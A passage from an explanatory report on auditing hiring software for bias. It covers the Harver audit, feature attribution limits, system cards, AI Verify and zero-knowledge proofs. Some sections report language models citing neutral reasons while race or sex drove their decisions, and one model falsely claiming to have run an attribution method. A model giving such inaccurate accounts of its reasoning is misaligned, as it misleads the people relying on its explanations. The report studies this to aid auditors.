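- inspected selected samples of the test data
- questioned the staff who oversee the testing and risk assessment.

The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include recalculating the ratios from the full data or running the games' scoring models, and it gives no sample sizes. Most of this evidence came from Harver. Under ISAE 3000, evidence is generally considered more reliable when it comes from outside the auditee or when the auditor obtains it directly.

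In a short passage on independence, BABL AI states that the fee did not depend on the decision. It also says it meets the definitions of independence set by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and by ForHumanity, an organisation that writes audit criteria.

In a one-sentence opinion, BABL AI concludes that Harver's bias testing and results, as of 17 July 2025, are "prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria". It gives no opinion on whether the games are fair, whether they predict job performance or how they will treat later applicants.

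### What Harver had to do to pass

A table after the letter gives "PASS" for disparate impact, governance, risk assessment and the overall result. The stated objective was to ensure that Harver had done enough testing, though readers could easily mistake the first "PASS" for a finding that the games have no disparate impact.

To pass on disparate impact, Harver had to describe its data, justify its definition of a favourable outcome, and correctly calculate the selection rates, impact ratios, margins of error and statistical significance. It did not have to reach a minimum ratio. If a ratio fell below 0.8, Harver had to give a justification based on the possible causes, and BABL AI defines a justification as a compelling reason, not just an explanation. None of the ratios Harver calculated was below 0.8, but a company with a ratio of 0.5 could have passed if the auditor accepted its justification.

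Meeting the criteria also doesn't guarantee that a company obeys the law. BABL AI's criteria allow a company to infer applicants' race or sex if it can justify the method, but New York forbids auditors to infer them. This probably made no difference to the Harver audit, which left out applicants whose group was unknown.

For governance, Harver had to name who was accountable for disparate impact and show that they had real influence over changes to the product and had carried out their duties. It named its AI Algorithmic Risk Committee. For risk assessment, it had to list the risks, score the severity and likelihood of each, and justify its priorities. It also had to record each risk's source and any controls, but could enter "unknown" for either.

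The published report contains the criteria and results but little of the evidence. A reader learns that Harver ranked its risks, but not what they were or what Harver did about them.

BABL AI also lists nine characteristics that the analysis did not cover, including age, disability and religion. It states that the audit "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'" and is not intended to show compliance with any other law. In a footnote, it adds that reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee.

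### The summary at the front

Readers of *Understanding Your Assessment* meet a plain-language summary before they reach BABL AI's report. It makes much larger claims.

| | Summary | BABL AI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The tools are "fair and unbiased" | The audit did not certify the model as free of bias |
| Standard applied | The assessments meet "the required standards for fairness" | Harver's testing and results meet BABL AI's criteria |
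| Legal position | The yearly audit ensures that the tools are "legally compliant" | The audit covers only Local Law 144's bias audit requirement, and leaves out others such as notices to candidates |

Local Law 144 does not require the games to meet any standard of fairness. An applicant who read only the summary would reasonably believe that an outside expert had found the games unbiased, but BABL AI expressly declined to say so.

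ISAE 3000 requires an auditor to read other material published in the same document as the assurance report and tell the company about any serious inconsistency between the two. If the company does not correct it, the auditor can take legal advice, describe the inconsistency in the report, withhold the report or withdraw. This rule would help little if Harver added the summary after BABL AI had finished. Auditors could guard against that with a contract that requires clients to show them any public description of the opinion.

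Like Harver, the assessment company HiringBranch overstated an auditor's opinion. It announced in a May 2025 press release that it "proves its candidate skills assessments are unbiased", following an audit by BABL AI under the same law. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, uses the term "audit washing" for the danger that an audit will lend credibility to an inadequate system. The Harver summary shows how this can happen even when the auditor has stated the limits clearly.

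### Process and outcome

An opinion on a company's testing can point in the opposite direction from a finding about its product. Two versions of Larkfield illustrate this.

| | Opinion on the testing | Finding on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor correctly reports a ratio of 0.60 and justifies it | Pass | Women do much worse than men |
| The true ratio is 0.95, but the vendor has lost half its records | Fail | Women do almost as well as men |

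The hospital would want both the ratio, which describes what happened to past applicants, and the opinion, which helps the hospital decide whether to believe the ratio. Good testing also makes the vendor more likely to notice if a later version of Larkfield is worse.

Some assurance is even less directly about outcomes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal treatment of AI agents, contrasts an ISAE 3000 engagement on how one system behaves with certification of how a company manages its AI. The Harver audit falls between the two because it covered one product's results but judged them mainly by how Harver had produced them.

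### Checking statements or testing directly

The main practical argument for checking an auditee's statements is that it costs less than testing the algorithms directly. Some organisations use hundreds of algorithms, and an auditor can cover more of them by reviewing tests the company's staff have already done. The company can also keep applicants' records in-house, which reduces the risk to applicants' privacy. Financial audits work the same way, in that a company prepares its accounts and the auditor checks them.

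Lam and colleagues also argue that an auditor who designs and runs a test may lack the independence to judge whether it was a good one. If the company runs the test, the auditor has no work of their own to defend. But Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. Brown goes further, calling direct engagements "more thorough" and recommending them for companies that need to convince a regulator or a large customer.

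For impact ratios, direct testing has the better case. Once the auditor has the data, an ordinary laptop could recalculate every ratio in the Harver audit within seconds. The company could remove names and contact details before sharing the data, which would solve much of the privacy problem. A vendor whose sales depend on the result has a stronger motive to choose a flattering method than an auditor does, though the concern about auditors judging their own tests is reasonable.

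The comparison with financial audits is also a reason to collect more direct evidence. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance. An auditor of Larkfield could similarly ask several hospitals how many people applied and how many the tool selected, then compare the answers with the vendor's table. An attestation engagement allows both recalculation and outside confirmation, so an auditor could do this without taking over all the testing. For governance, however, an auditor can only examine how a company assigns responsibility and whether people do their jobs.

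But direct testing would not make up for weak criteria. If BABL AI had recalculated Harver's ratios, it would have obtained the same pooled figures. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass, so a firm could lose clients if it were the only one to require separate results for each position.

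## What explanation tools can show about bias

An impact ratio can show that Larkfield selects women less often than men, but not why. Some platforms explain individual decisions, for example with a chart of what raised or lowered an applicant's score. An auditor can use these explanations to look for the cause of a disparity. They are much weaker evidence that a product is fair, although vendors may offer them as proof.

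### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for a model's output. SHAP, the most widely used tool, calculates the shares with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For input *i*, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs other than *i*, including the empty set. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* keep this applicant's values and the rest take values from other applicants. The formula averages the change in *v* from adding input *i*, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

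For a model with only two inputs, A and B, the value for A is:

φ(A) = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

Suppose Larkfield scores nurses only on experience and career breaks, and a quarter of the applicants fall into each of these four groups.

| Larkfield's score | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 80 | 50 |
| Inexperienced | 60 | 50 |

The average score is 60. An experienced nurse who has had a career break scores 50. If the calculation fixes only her experience, the average is 65. If it fixes only her career break, the average is 50. Her attributions are therefore:

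- experience: ½ (65 − 60) + ½ (50 − 50) = +2.5
- career break: ½ (50 − 60) + ½ (50 − 65) = −12.5

The two values add up to −10, the difference between her score and the average. This property, called completeness, makes the chart look like a full account of the decision.

But the +2.5 for experience is easy to misread, because experience did not change this nurse's score, which would still have been 50 without it. The value is positive because the formula also averages over applicants who have not had a break, and experience raises their scores.

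### Counterfactual explanations and written reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. If the hospital interviews everyone who scores above 70, the explanation for the nurse is that she would have got an interview without the career break. An auditor can check this by removing the break from her application and running Larkfield again. However, several changes might each have altered the decision, so an explanation that mentions one does not rule out the others.

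Language models can explain their answers in words, either before answering, as a "chain of thought", or afterwards. They produce this text in the same way as any other, and nothing guarantees that it describes how they reached the answer. The same is true of explanations given as numbers. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), researchers asked three language models for feature attributions on the task of matching database records. None of the models ran a formal attribution method, although ChatGPT-5's output included a claim that it had.

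### Uses in a bias audit

Explanation tools are most valuable for finding features that stand in for a protected characteristic. If career breaks often have large negative attributions, an auditor of Larkfield would know to check how many men and how many women have had one, and then how much the impact ratio improves if the model ignores career breaks.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a suspected stand-in for race more directly. They added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Some résumés named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and of similar standing. The college name alone biased the language models' hiring decisions. They then used a separate set of examples to find the pattern of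 internal activity that corresponded to race in each open model, and neutralised it. The bias fell significantly, which is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college. An auditor would need access to the model's internal workings to repeat this.

Explanations can also expose errors. If Larkfield's chart for a nurse shows a large deduction for having no licence, but she has one, the software has misread her résumé. The auditor could then check whether it misreads foreign licences more often, which might explain a low impact ratio for some ethnic groups.

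An explanation gives a rejected applicant something specific to contest. The nurse could reply that she kept up her training during the break. But some applicants may get more useful explanations than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical candidates with identical qualifications, both rejected. The candidate with a stereotypically white male name learns which experience is missing and that he could be reconsidered, while the candidate with a Black woman's name learns only that she does not appear to meet the requirements. The impact ratio would not reveal this difference, because the decisions are the same. An auditor could look for it by changing only the name on an application and comparing the explanations.

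### A zero for race

Suppose Larkfield receives each applicant's race and distance from the hospital, and selects everyone who lives within 10 kilometres.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Live within 10 km, so selected | 80 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The impact ratio for Black applicants is far below 0.8, although the model does not use race. One Black applicant, for example, is rejected because they live further away. If selection counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the model's average output is 0.55 and its output for this applicant is 0.

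To calculate the attribution for race, SHAP has to fix the applicant's race and fill in a distance from other people's records. The average output is 0.55 when SHAP draws the distance from all applicants and 0.30 when it draws only from Black applicants. Both are established versions of the method, so the attribution for race depends on which one is used.

| Distances drawn from | Attribution for race | Attribution for distance |
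|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | −0.55 |
| Black applicants only | −0.125 | −0.425 |

The first version correctly shows that the model ignores race. The second also reflects that race predicts distance. A vendor using the first version could truthfully report an attribution of zero for race in every decision, even though Larkfield selected Black applicants at less than half the rate of white ones. If race were not an input, as in the pymetrics models, the chart would not list it.

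*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four real datasets, and found that their explanations often conflicted. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to decide which method to trust. An auditor should therefore state which method and settings produced an explanation, and test its conclusion on the model itself.

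### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these weaknesses are unavoidable. It considers someone who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model would respond to a change in one input, such as whether Larkfield's score would change if this applicant lived slightly closer.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, the attribution for an input depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

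- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the comparison data lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with a simple pattern of straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, every rule for interpreting the attribution satisfies:

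specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the distance example, sensitivity is the chance of detecting that the score responds to distance, and specificity is the chance of correctly concluding that it does not. Each is the lowest such chance across all models of that type. Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for each, so using the attribution is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

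The proof relies on SHAP comparing the applicant with other people, who may be very different. Whatever a model does near the applicant, one can adjust its behaviour elsewhere until the attribution reaches any chosen value. SHAP could therefore give distance an attribution of zero in two models even if only one of them responds to a small change in distance.

This is a worst-case result, so not every attribution is misleading. Most methods work correctly on linear models. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on real data, they found that SHAP was close to guessing, both at identifying which inputs mattered locally and at predicting whether to raise or lower them. Simpler methods sometimes did better on data in tables. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For example, an auditor could vary the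 distance on an application and record Larkfield's score each time.

A second theorem concerns correlated inputs, which are exactly what an auditor looking for stand-ins has to deal with. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of inputs by importance cannot have all three of these properties:

- faithful: it reflects the model it describes
- stable: it stays the same if the developer retrains the model
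- complete: it puts every pair of inputs in order.

The theorem assumes that training can produce equally good models that rely on two correlated inputs in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it cannot also be stable. In the paper's example, a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio is trained 20 times on the same data. SHAP can rank income first in about half of the resulting models and the ratio first in the rest. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings like these. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear.

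They also conclude that using SHAP to audit for stand-ins is unreliable when inputs are correlated. The instability is less of a problem for an auditor who examines only the version of Larkfield the hospital uses, because that version does not change during the audit. But a finding that postcode matters little may not hold after the next update.

### Reasons that omit race and sex

A language model can act on an applicant's race or sex without mentioning it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their software ran name tests and similar comparisons, changing only one characteristic of an application. When a decision changed, another language model checked whether the stated reasons cited that characteristic. The researchers counted a bias as unstated if the reasons cited it in no more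 than 30% of those cases.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five for applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Acceptance rates mostly differed by 3 to 5 percentage points. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

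Some of these findings are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for about a third of the detected biases includes zero, and the models are from 2025. But Karvonen and Marks found the same pattern with a different method. When they added realistic details to a hiring prompt, such as a description of the company's culture, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning consistently contained neutral justifications. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) also reports explanations that hide the influence of social bias.

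An auditor who finds no mention of race in the reasons a model gives for its decisions has learned very little about whether race affected them. The auditor would learn much more from a name test, which changes only the names in the inputs to suggest a different race and checks whether the decisions change.

### Whether explanations help people notice bias

An explanation might still be useful if it helped recruiters recognise and correct a biased recommendation. The evidence suggests that an explanation can help recruiters notice bias when it shows the protected characteristic, but that noticing bias does not necessarily lead to fairer decisions.

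In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw applicants' gender, and others saw their college instead, with women's colleges serving as a proxy for gender. Some also saw a chart of how each input had affected the prediction.

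The charts made participants more likely to recognise the bias when gender was listed, but had no significant effect on recognition when the model used colleges instead. In both cases, participants who saw the charts accepted fewer women, so their decisions were less fair. The researchers then told participants about the bias and, in some groups, which colleges were associated with women. When the model used colleges, this information combined with the charts led to fairer decisions. A recruiter may therefore need the results of a bias audit to make good use of an explanation.

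The design of a chart also affects how biased a model seems. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw seven decisions by a loan model, which in most of the surveys was biased against women. Adding numbers for each input's effect to one type of chart improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations but increased the perception of bias by only 0.22. In another experiment, a more complicated chart made the same biased model seem less biased and more trustworthy. Sex was one of only a few inputs displayed, so these participants had an easier task than someone looking for an input that stands in for sex.

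Extra information can also reassure people when it should not. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people predictions about who would pass the American bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was less accurate than predicting that everyone would pass, although its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

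All the extra information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the importance of each input, so the experiment did not test a good explanation. The experiment does show that the amount of detail on a platform's dashboard does not indicate whether the detail is relevant to bias.

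Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers balanced the recommendations across groups and simulated the charts. They then measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. This gap was smallest with the charts, but participants also made more decisions in that condition, and having more decisions reduces the gaps that arise by chance.

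| | Decisions per person | Average gap by race, in points | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | about 14 |

The last column shows the average gap for people with no racial bias who make the right decision 60% of the time, as these participants did. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers. But the results are so close to what chance would produce that chance could explain the whole improvement, so it can't be credited to the charts.

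Explanations can help people catch other kinds of mistake. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering law school admission questions recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its written reasoning, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. But unlike a flaw in an argument, which a reader can find by reading carefully, a disparity may be visible only across hundreds of applications.

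Professional recruiters may not do better than the volunteers in these studies. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation improved the managers' opinion of the dashboard, but in most groups it did not improve their answers to five factual questions about it. Managers who knew little about AI did worse with counterfactual explanations, answering 2.4 questions correctly on average instead of 2.9. Those who knew most about AI improved from 2.0 to 3.4 when they saw which inputs mattered, although their starting score was unusually low. The study did not test whether the managers could detect bias, but they would need to understand the dashboard to do so.

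### What a platform can honestly promise

A vendor can measure whether its explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually behaves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test for language models. A second model, the predictor, sees one of the first model's answers and predicts its answer to a similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

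normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors guess 80% of Larkfield's decisions correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. A gain of 1 would mean the explanations made predictions perfect, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, business and ethics. The models' explanations helped predictors anticipate the models' behaviour, with gains ranging from 0.11 to 0.37. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In a task about predicting people's income, changing a person's sex or race was no more likely than changing other details to expose a misleading explanation.

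That last result is compatible with the unstated biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. A preference worth 3 percentage points changes the outcome of few applications, so leaving it out of the explanations would barely affect the gain. Larkfield could score well on this test and still have a bias that never appears in its explanations. A company under audit can also produce misleading explanations, so an auditor should generate the explanations independently where possible.

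Larkfield's vendor could honestly state that the explanations from version 4.2 achieved a gain of 0.30 on 1,000 pairs of nursing applications, and name the predictor models used. It would need to give all these details because the score depends on the applications and the predictors, and a new version may behave differently. An auditor could repeat the test and give an opinion on whether the figure is right. The vendor could not use the figure or the opinion to claim that Larkfield is fair, or that any particular applicant's explanation is correct.

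## What disclosures, testing toolkits and cryptographic proofs can show

Larkfield's vendor could try to reassure the hospital without explaining any individual decision. It could publish documents about the product, run standard testing software on it, or supply a cryptographic proof that the model meets a stated measure of fairness. The hospital would have to trust the vendor for every figure in a document. A proof would remove the need to trust the vendor's arithmetic, but the hospital would still have to find out where the data came from.

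### Model cards, system cards and datasheets

A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its makers collected it and whom it covers. A model card describes a trained model, its intended uses and its test results, ideally with separate results for each group. A system card describes a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. If Larkfield's datasheet showed that 90% of the nurses in its training data were women, the hospital would know to look closely at the results for men.

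The company that built a product writes its disclosures and chooses which tests to report. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long system cards for their language models that other companies can build into hiring tools. Demographic bias takes up about three pages of a recent Anthropic card and one page of a recent OpenAI card.

The Anthropic card, dated 1 September 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gives results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a public set of questions about age, race, gender, disability and other characteristics. Each question has two versions. In one example, a book club's members meet two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the model has to say who was forgetful. The first version gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". The second adds that the 22-year-old could not remember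 some of the members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer.

The bias score is positive if the model's mistakes lean towards social stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them.

| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a clue | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy with a clue | 89.9% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Bias score without a clue | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.55% |
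| Bias score with a clue | −0.91% | −2.00% | 1.77% |

The score of −0.91% means that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more reluctant to name the right person when the answer would confirm a stereotype.

These are good results, but they are weak evidence about a résumé screener built on the same model. Every BBQ question has a right answer, while a recruiter choosing between two qualified nurses cannot reply "unknown". Anthropic also ran the test without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor would normally add. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details in a hiring prompt can bring out bias. BBQ dates from 2021, so a newer model may have been trained on the questions.

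OpenAI's June 2026 card for GPT-5.6 reports a single bias test. The user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. An older model, GPT-4o, rates whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes.

OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that had drawn biased replies from an earlier model. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the measured rate of harmful differences by ten before publishing it in the card. The published figure might be a reasonable estimate for ordinary use, but an auditor would want to see the original figure and the evidence for the factor of ten.

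The test in the GPT-5.6 card also covers fewer groups than an earlier OpenAI study that used the same approach. The card compares only male and female names, while *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* compared four racial and ethnic groups as well as two genders. OpenAI acknowledged that the earlier study dealt mainly with English and common US names.

Because Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests, the hospital could not use the cards to decide which model is less biased. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its model about ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

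Neither card names an outside tester for bias, although both name several for other risks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks, and the UK AI Security Institute tested how well GPT-5.6 could attack computer networks. The companies could evidently arrange outside testing for bias too.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that researchers still have limited insight into how a developer's choices affect fairness in the products built on its model. It recommends that developers disclose whom they supply, and that the companies deploying the models run their own rigorous tests, because those companies are closer to the people affected. Larkfield's vendor would therefore need its own results for nursing applicants, however well the underlying model's card had been checked and whatever the model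 scored on BBQ.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities regularly score how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose, giving each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, well below the previous year's.

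| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched public material |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 41 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other 6 |

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. But the index also changed between the two editions. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others became stricter. Companies that prepare their own reports also tend to score considerably higher, and fewer did so in 2025. The 17-point fall therefore doesn't measure how much less the industry discloses.

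The 2025 edition of the index has no indicator for bias alone, so it does not show how many companies publish bias results. It treats bias as one of many risks, and companies disclosed much less about risks than about their models' capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model. Five named outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only IBM published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluation.

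Companies did worse on disclosure about training data, averaging 15% on the indicators covering its size, languages, subject matter and availability. Eight companies scored zero. For most of these models, the public has nothing close to a full datasheet. None of the companies disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the questions used to test the models, so a reader of a system card cannot tell whether the model was trained on the test questions.

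A high score does not mean that a model is fair. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but would have earned the same points for disclosing unfavourable results. At the other end, xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that they shared no information about their models' training data or risks.

### What AI Verify does

A testing toolkit is software that calculates standard measures from a model and data that the user supplies. Singapore's AI Verify is an open-source example. AI Verify Foundation, the organisation behind it, offers a tutorial based on an invented lender whose model predicts which borrowers will default. A user goes through these steps:

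1. The user uploads the trained model as a file.
2. The user uploads test data, including the correct answer for each person. In the tutorial, the same file of invented borrowers also provides the background data for explanations.
3. The user chooses the fairness measures through a guided menu called the Fairness Tree, which AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* describes.
4. The toolkit runs the model on the data and calculates the results. For a model that sorts people into categories, AI Verify Foundation's *7 provide test args* lists three required tests. They cover fairness, robustness (how well the model copes with altered inputs) and explainability, for which the toolkit uses SHAP, the feature attribution method.
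5. The user completes checklists about how the company developed and manages the system, and cites documents as evidence.
6. The toolkit combines the test results and the checklists into a report.

The AI Verify toolkit runs only black-box tests, according to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, so it does not examine the model's code. Fairness is a small part of the checklists, which cover eleven principles. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 6 checks on fairness and 1 on explainability, compared with 17 on safety and 15 on transparency.

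AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a 71-page example report on a fictional company's credit model. Its introduction says companies can use the results to demonstrate responsible AI and "build trust with their stakeholders". But AI Verify gives no pass or fail grade, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*, so a vendor could not accurately claim to have "passed AI Verify". Readers have to decide for themselves whether a disparity is acceptable.

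Larkfield might not be able to use the technical tests. The AI Verify Foundation offers them for "traditional" AI systems (*AI Verify Testing Toolkit*), specifically models that work on tables or images (*AIVT 2.0 Features*). If Larkfield turned each résumé into a row of figures, such as years of experience and length of career breaks, the vendor could test the model that scores those rows, but the test would miss any bias in how the software had read the résumés. If Larkfield sent the whole résumé to another company's language model, the vendor would have no model file to upload.

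### Why software cannot replace the auditor

A toolkit calculates whichever measure the user chooses, and that choice can determine whether the report shows a disparity. In the earlier example of conflicting fairness measures, Larkfield made errors at the same rate for both sexes, but the impact ratio for men was 0.79. A vendor could use the toolkit to compare error rates and correctly report no disparity, or to compare selection rates and correctly report that men fell just under the four-fifths threshold.

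The user of a testing toolkit also controls the data, and the toolkit cannot detect that a hospital using the system has been left out. An auditor can ask for a list of customers and refuse to sign the opinion if the list does not match the data. Because the opinion carries the auditor's name, a client or regulator can ask why the auditor accepted the data and hold the auditor responsible if the opinion is wrong.

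AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer Jun 2023* (2023) presents the framework as suitable for "self or independent assessment", so the same report could come from the vendor's own staff or an outside firm. The hospital should ask who ran the tests and who chose the data. Singapore Airlines recommends the toolkit as a starting point for self-assessment in *AI Verify Toolkit*, the foundation's page of user comments. This is sensible as long as nobody presents the result as an independent audit.

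Other toolkits raise the same issues. Microsoft lists two of its own: Fairlearn, an open-source package for measuring and reducing unfairness, and a dashboard that combines fairness, accuracy and explanations. Commercial governance platforms often add an inventory of a company's AI systems, records of who approved them, and documents to support an application for a management-system certificate. These records are useful to an auditor, but most come from the company being audited.

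A toolkit can also spread a poor method to all its users. *Risky Analysis*, World Privacy Forum's review of AI governance tools, has an appendix on measurement methods that some tools use unsuitably or out of context. For example, a tool might apply the four-fifths rule, which American agencies wrote for hiring, to a model that allocates medical treatment. The tool would calculate the ratio correctly but compare it with a threshold that has no basis for that use.

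Toolkits are still useful in audits. If the vendor and the auditor run the same open-source software on the same files, they should get the same figures, and any difference would point to a mistake in the files or settings. The auditor could then spend less time checking formulas and more checking where the records came from.

### How a company can prove something about a secret model

Vendors often refuse to show auditors their models, as Upstart did with its source code. A zero-knowledge proof offers a way round this by letting one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In the standard definition, given in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), both parties know a calculation *C*, and the prover convinces the verifier that it knows a secret *w* for which *C*(*w*) = 1.

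For Larkfield, *w* would be the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The proof could work like this:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the parameters. This is a short string of characters calculated from the parameters and a random number. It does not reveal the model, but the vendor cannot later substitute another model without the check failing.
2. The auditor supplies a set of test applicants and a requirement, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8.
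3. They agree on a calculation *C* that gives 1 only if the secret parameters match the commitment and the model meets the requirement on those applicants.
4. The vendor runs the calculation privately and produces a proof that the answer was 1.
5. The auditor checks the proof. If the true ratio were 0.7, the vendor would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. A simple kind of commitment shows how this can work for a total. For each applicant, let *m* be 1 if Larkfield selected the person and 0 if it did not, and let *r* be a secret random number. The vendor publishes:

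commitment = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ mod *p*

Here *g*, *h* and *p* are suitably chosen public numbers, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. The random number disguises the decision. Multiplying the commitments for all 100 women adds up the exponents:

product = *g*^(sum of *m*) × *h*^(sum of *r*) mod *p*

The vendor now reveals only the two sums. If it says it selected 40 women, the auditor calculates the right-hand side and checks that it equals the product. A false total would not match. The vendor does the same for the 100 men, of whom it selected 50, and the auditor obtains the impact ratio of 0.80 without learning any individual decision.

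For a full proof, the vendor also has to prove that each *m* is 0 or 1, because otherwise it could count one woman as five. Most importantly, it has to prove that the decisions came from the committed model. This takes the most computation, because the vendor has to prove every step the model took for every applicant.

### Cost and model size

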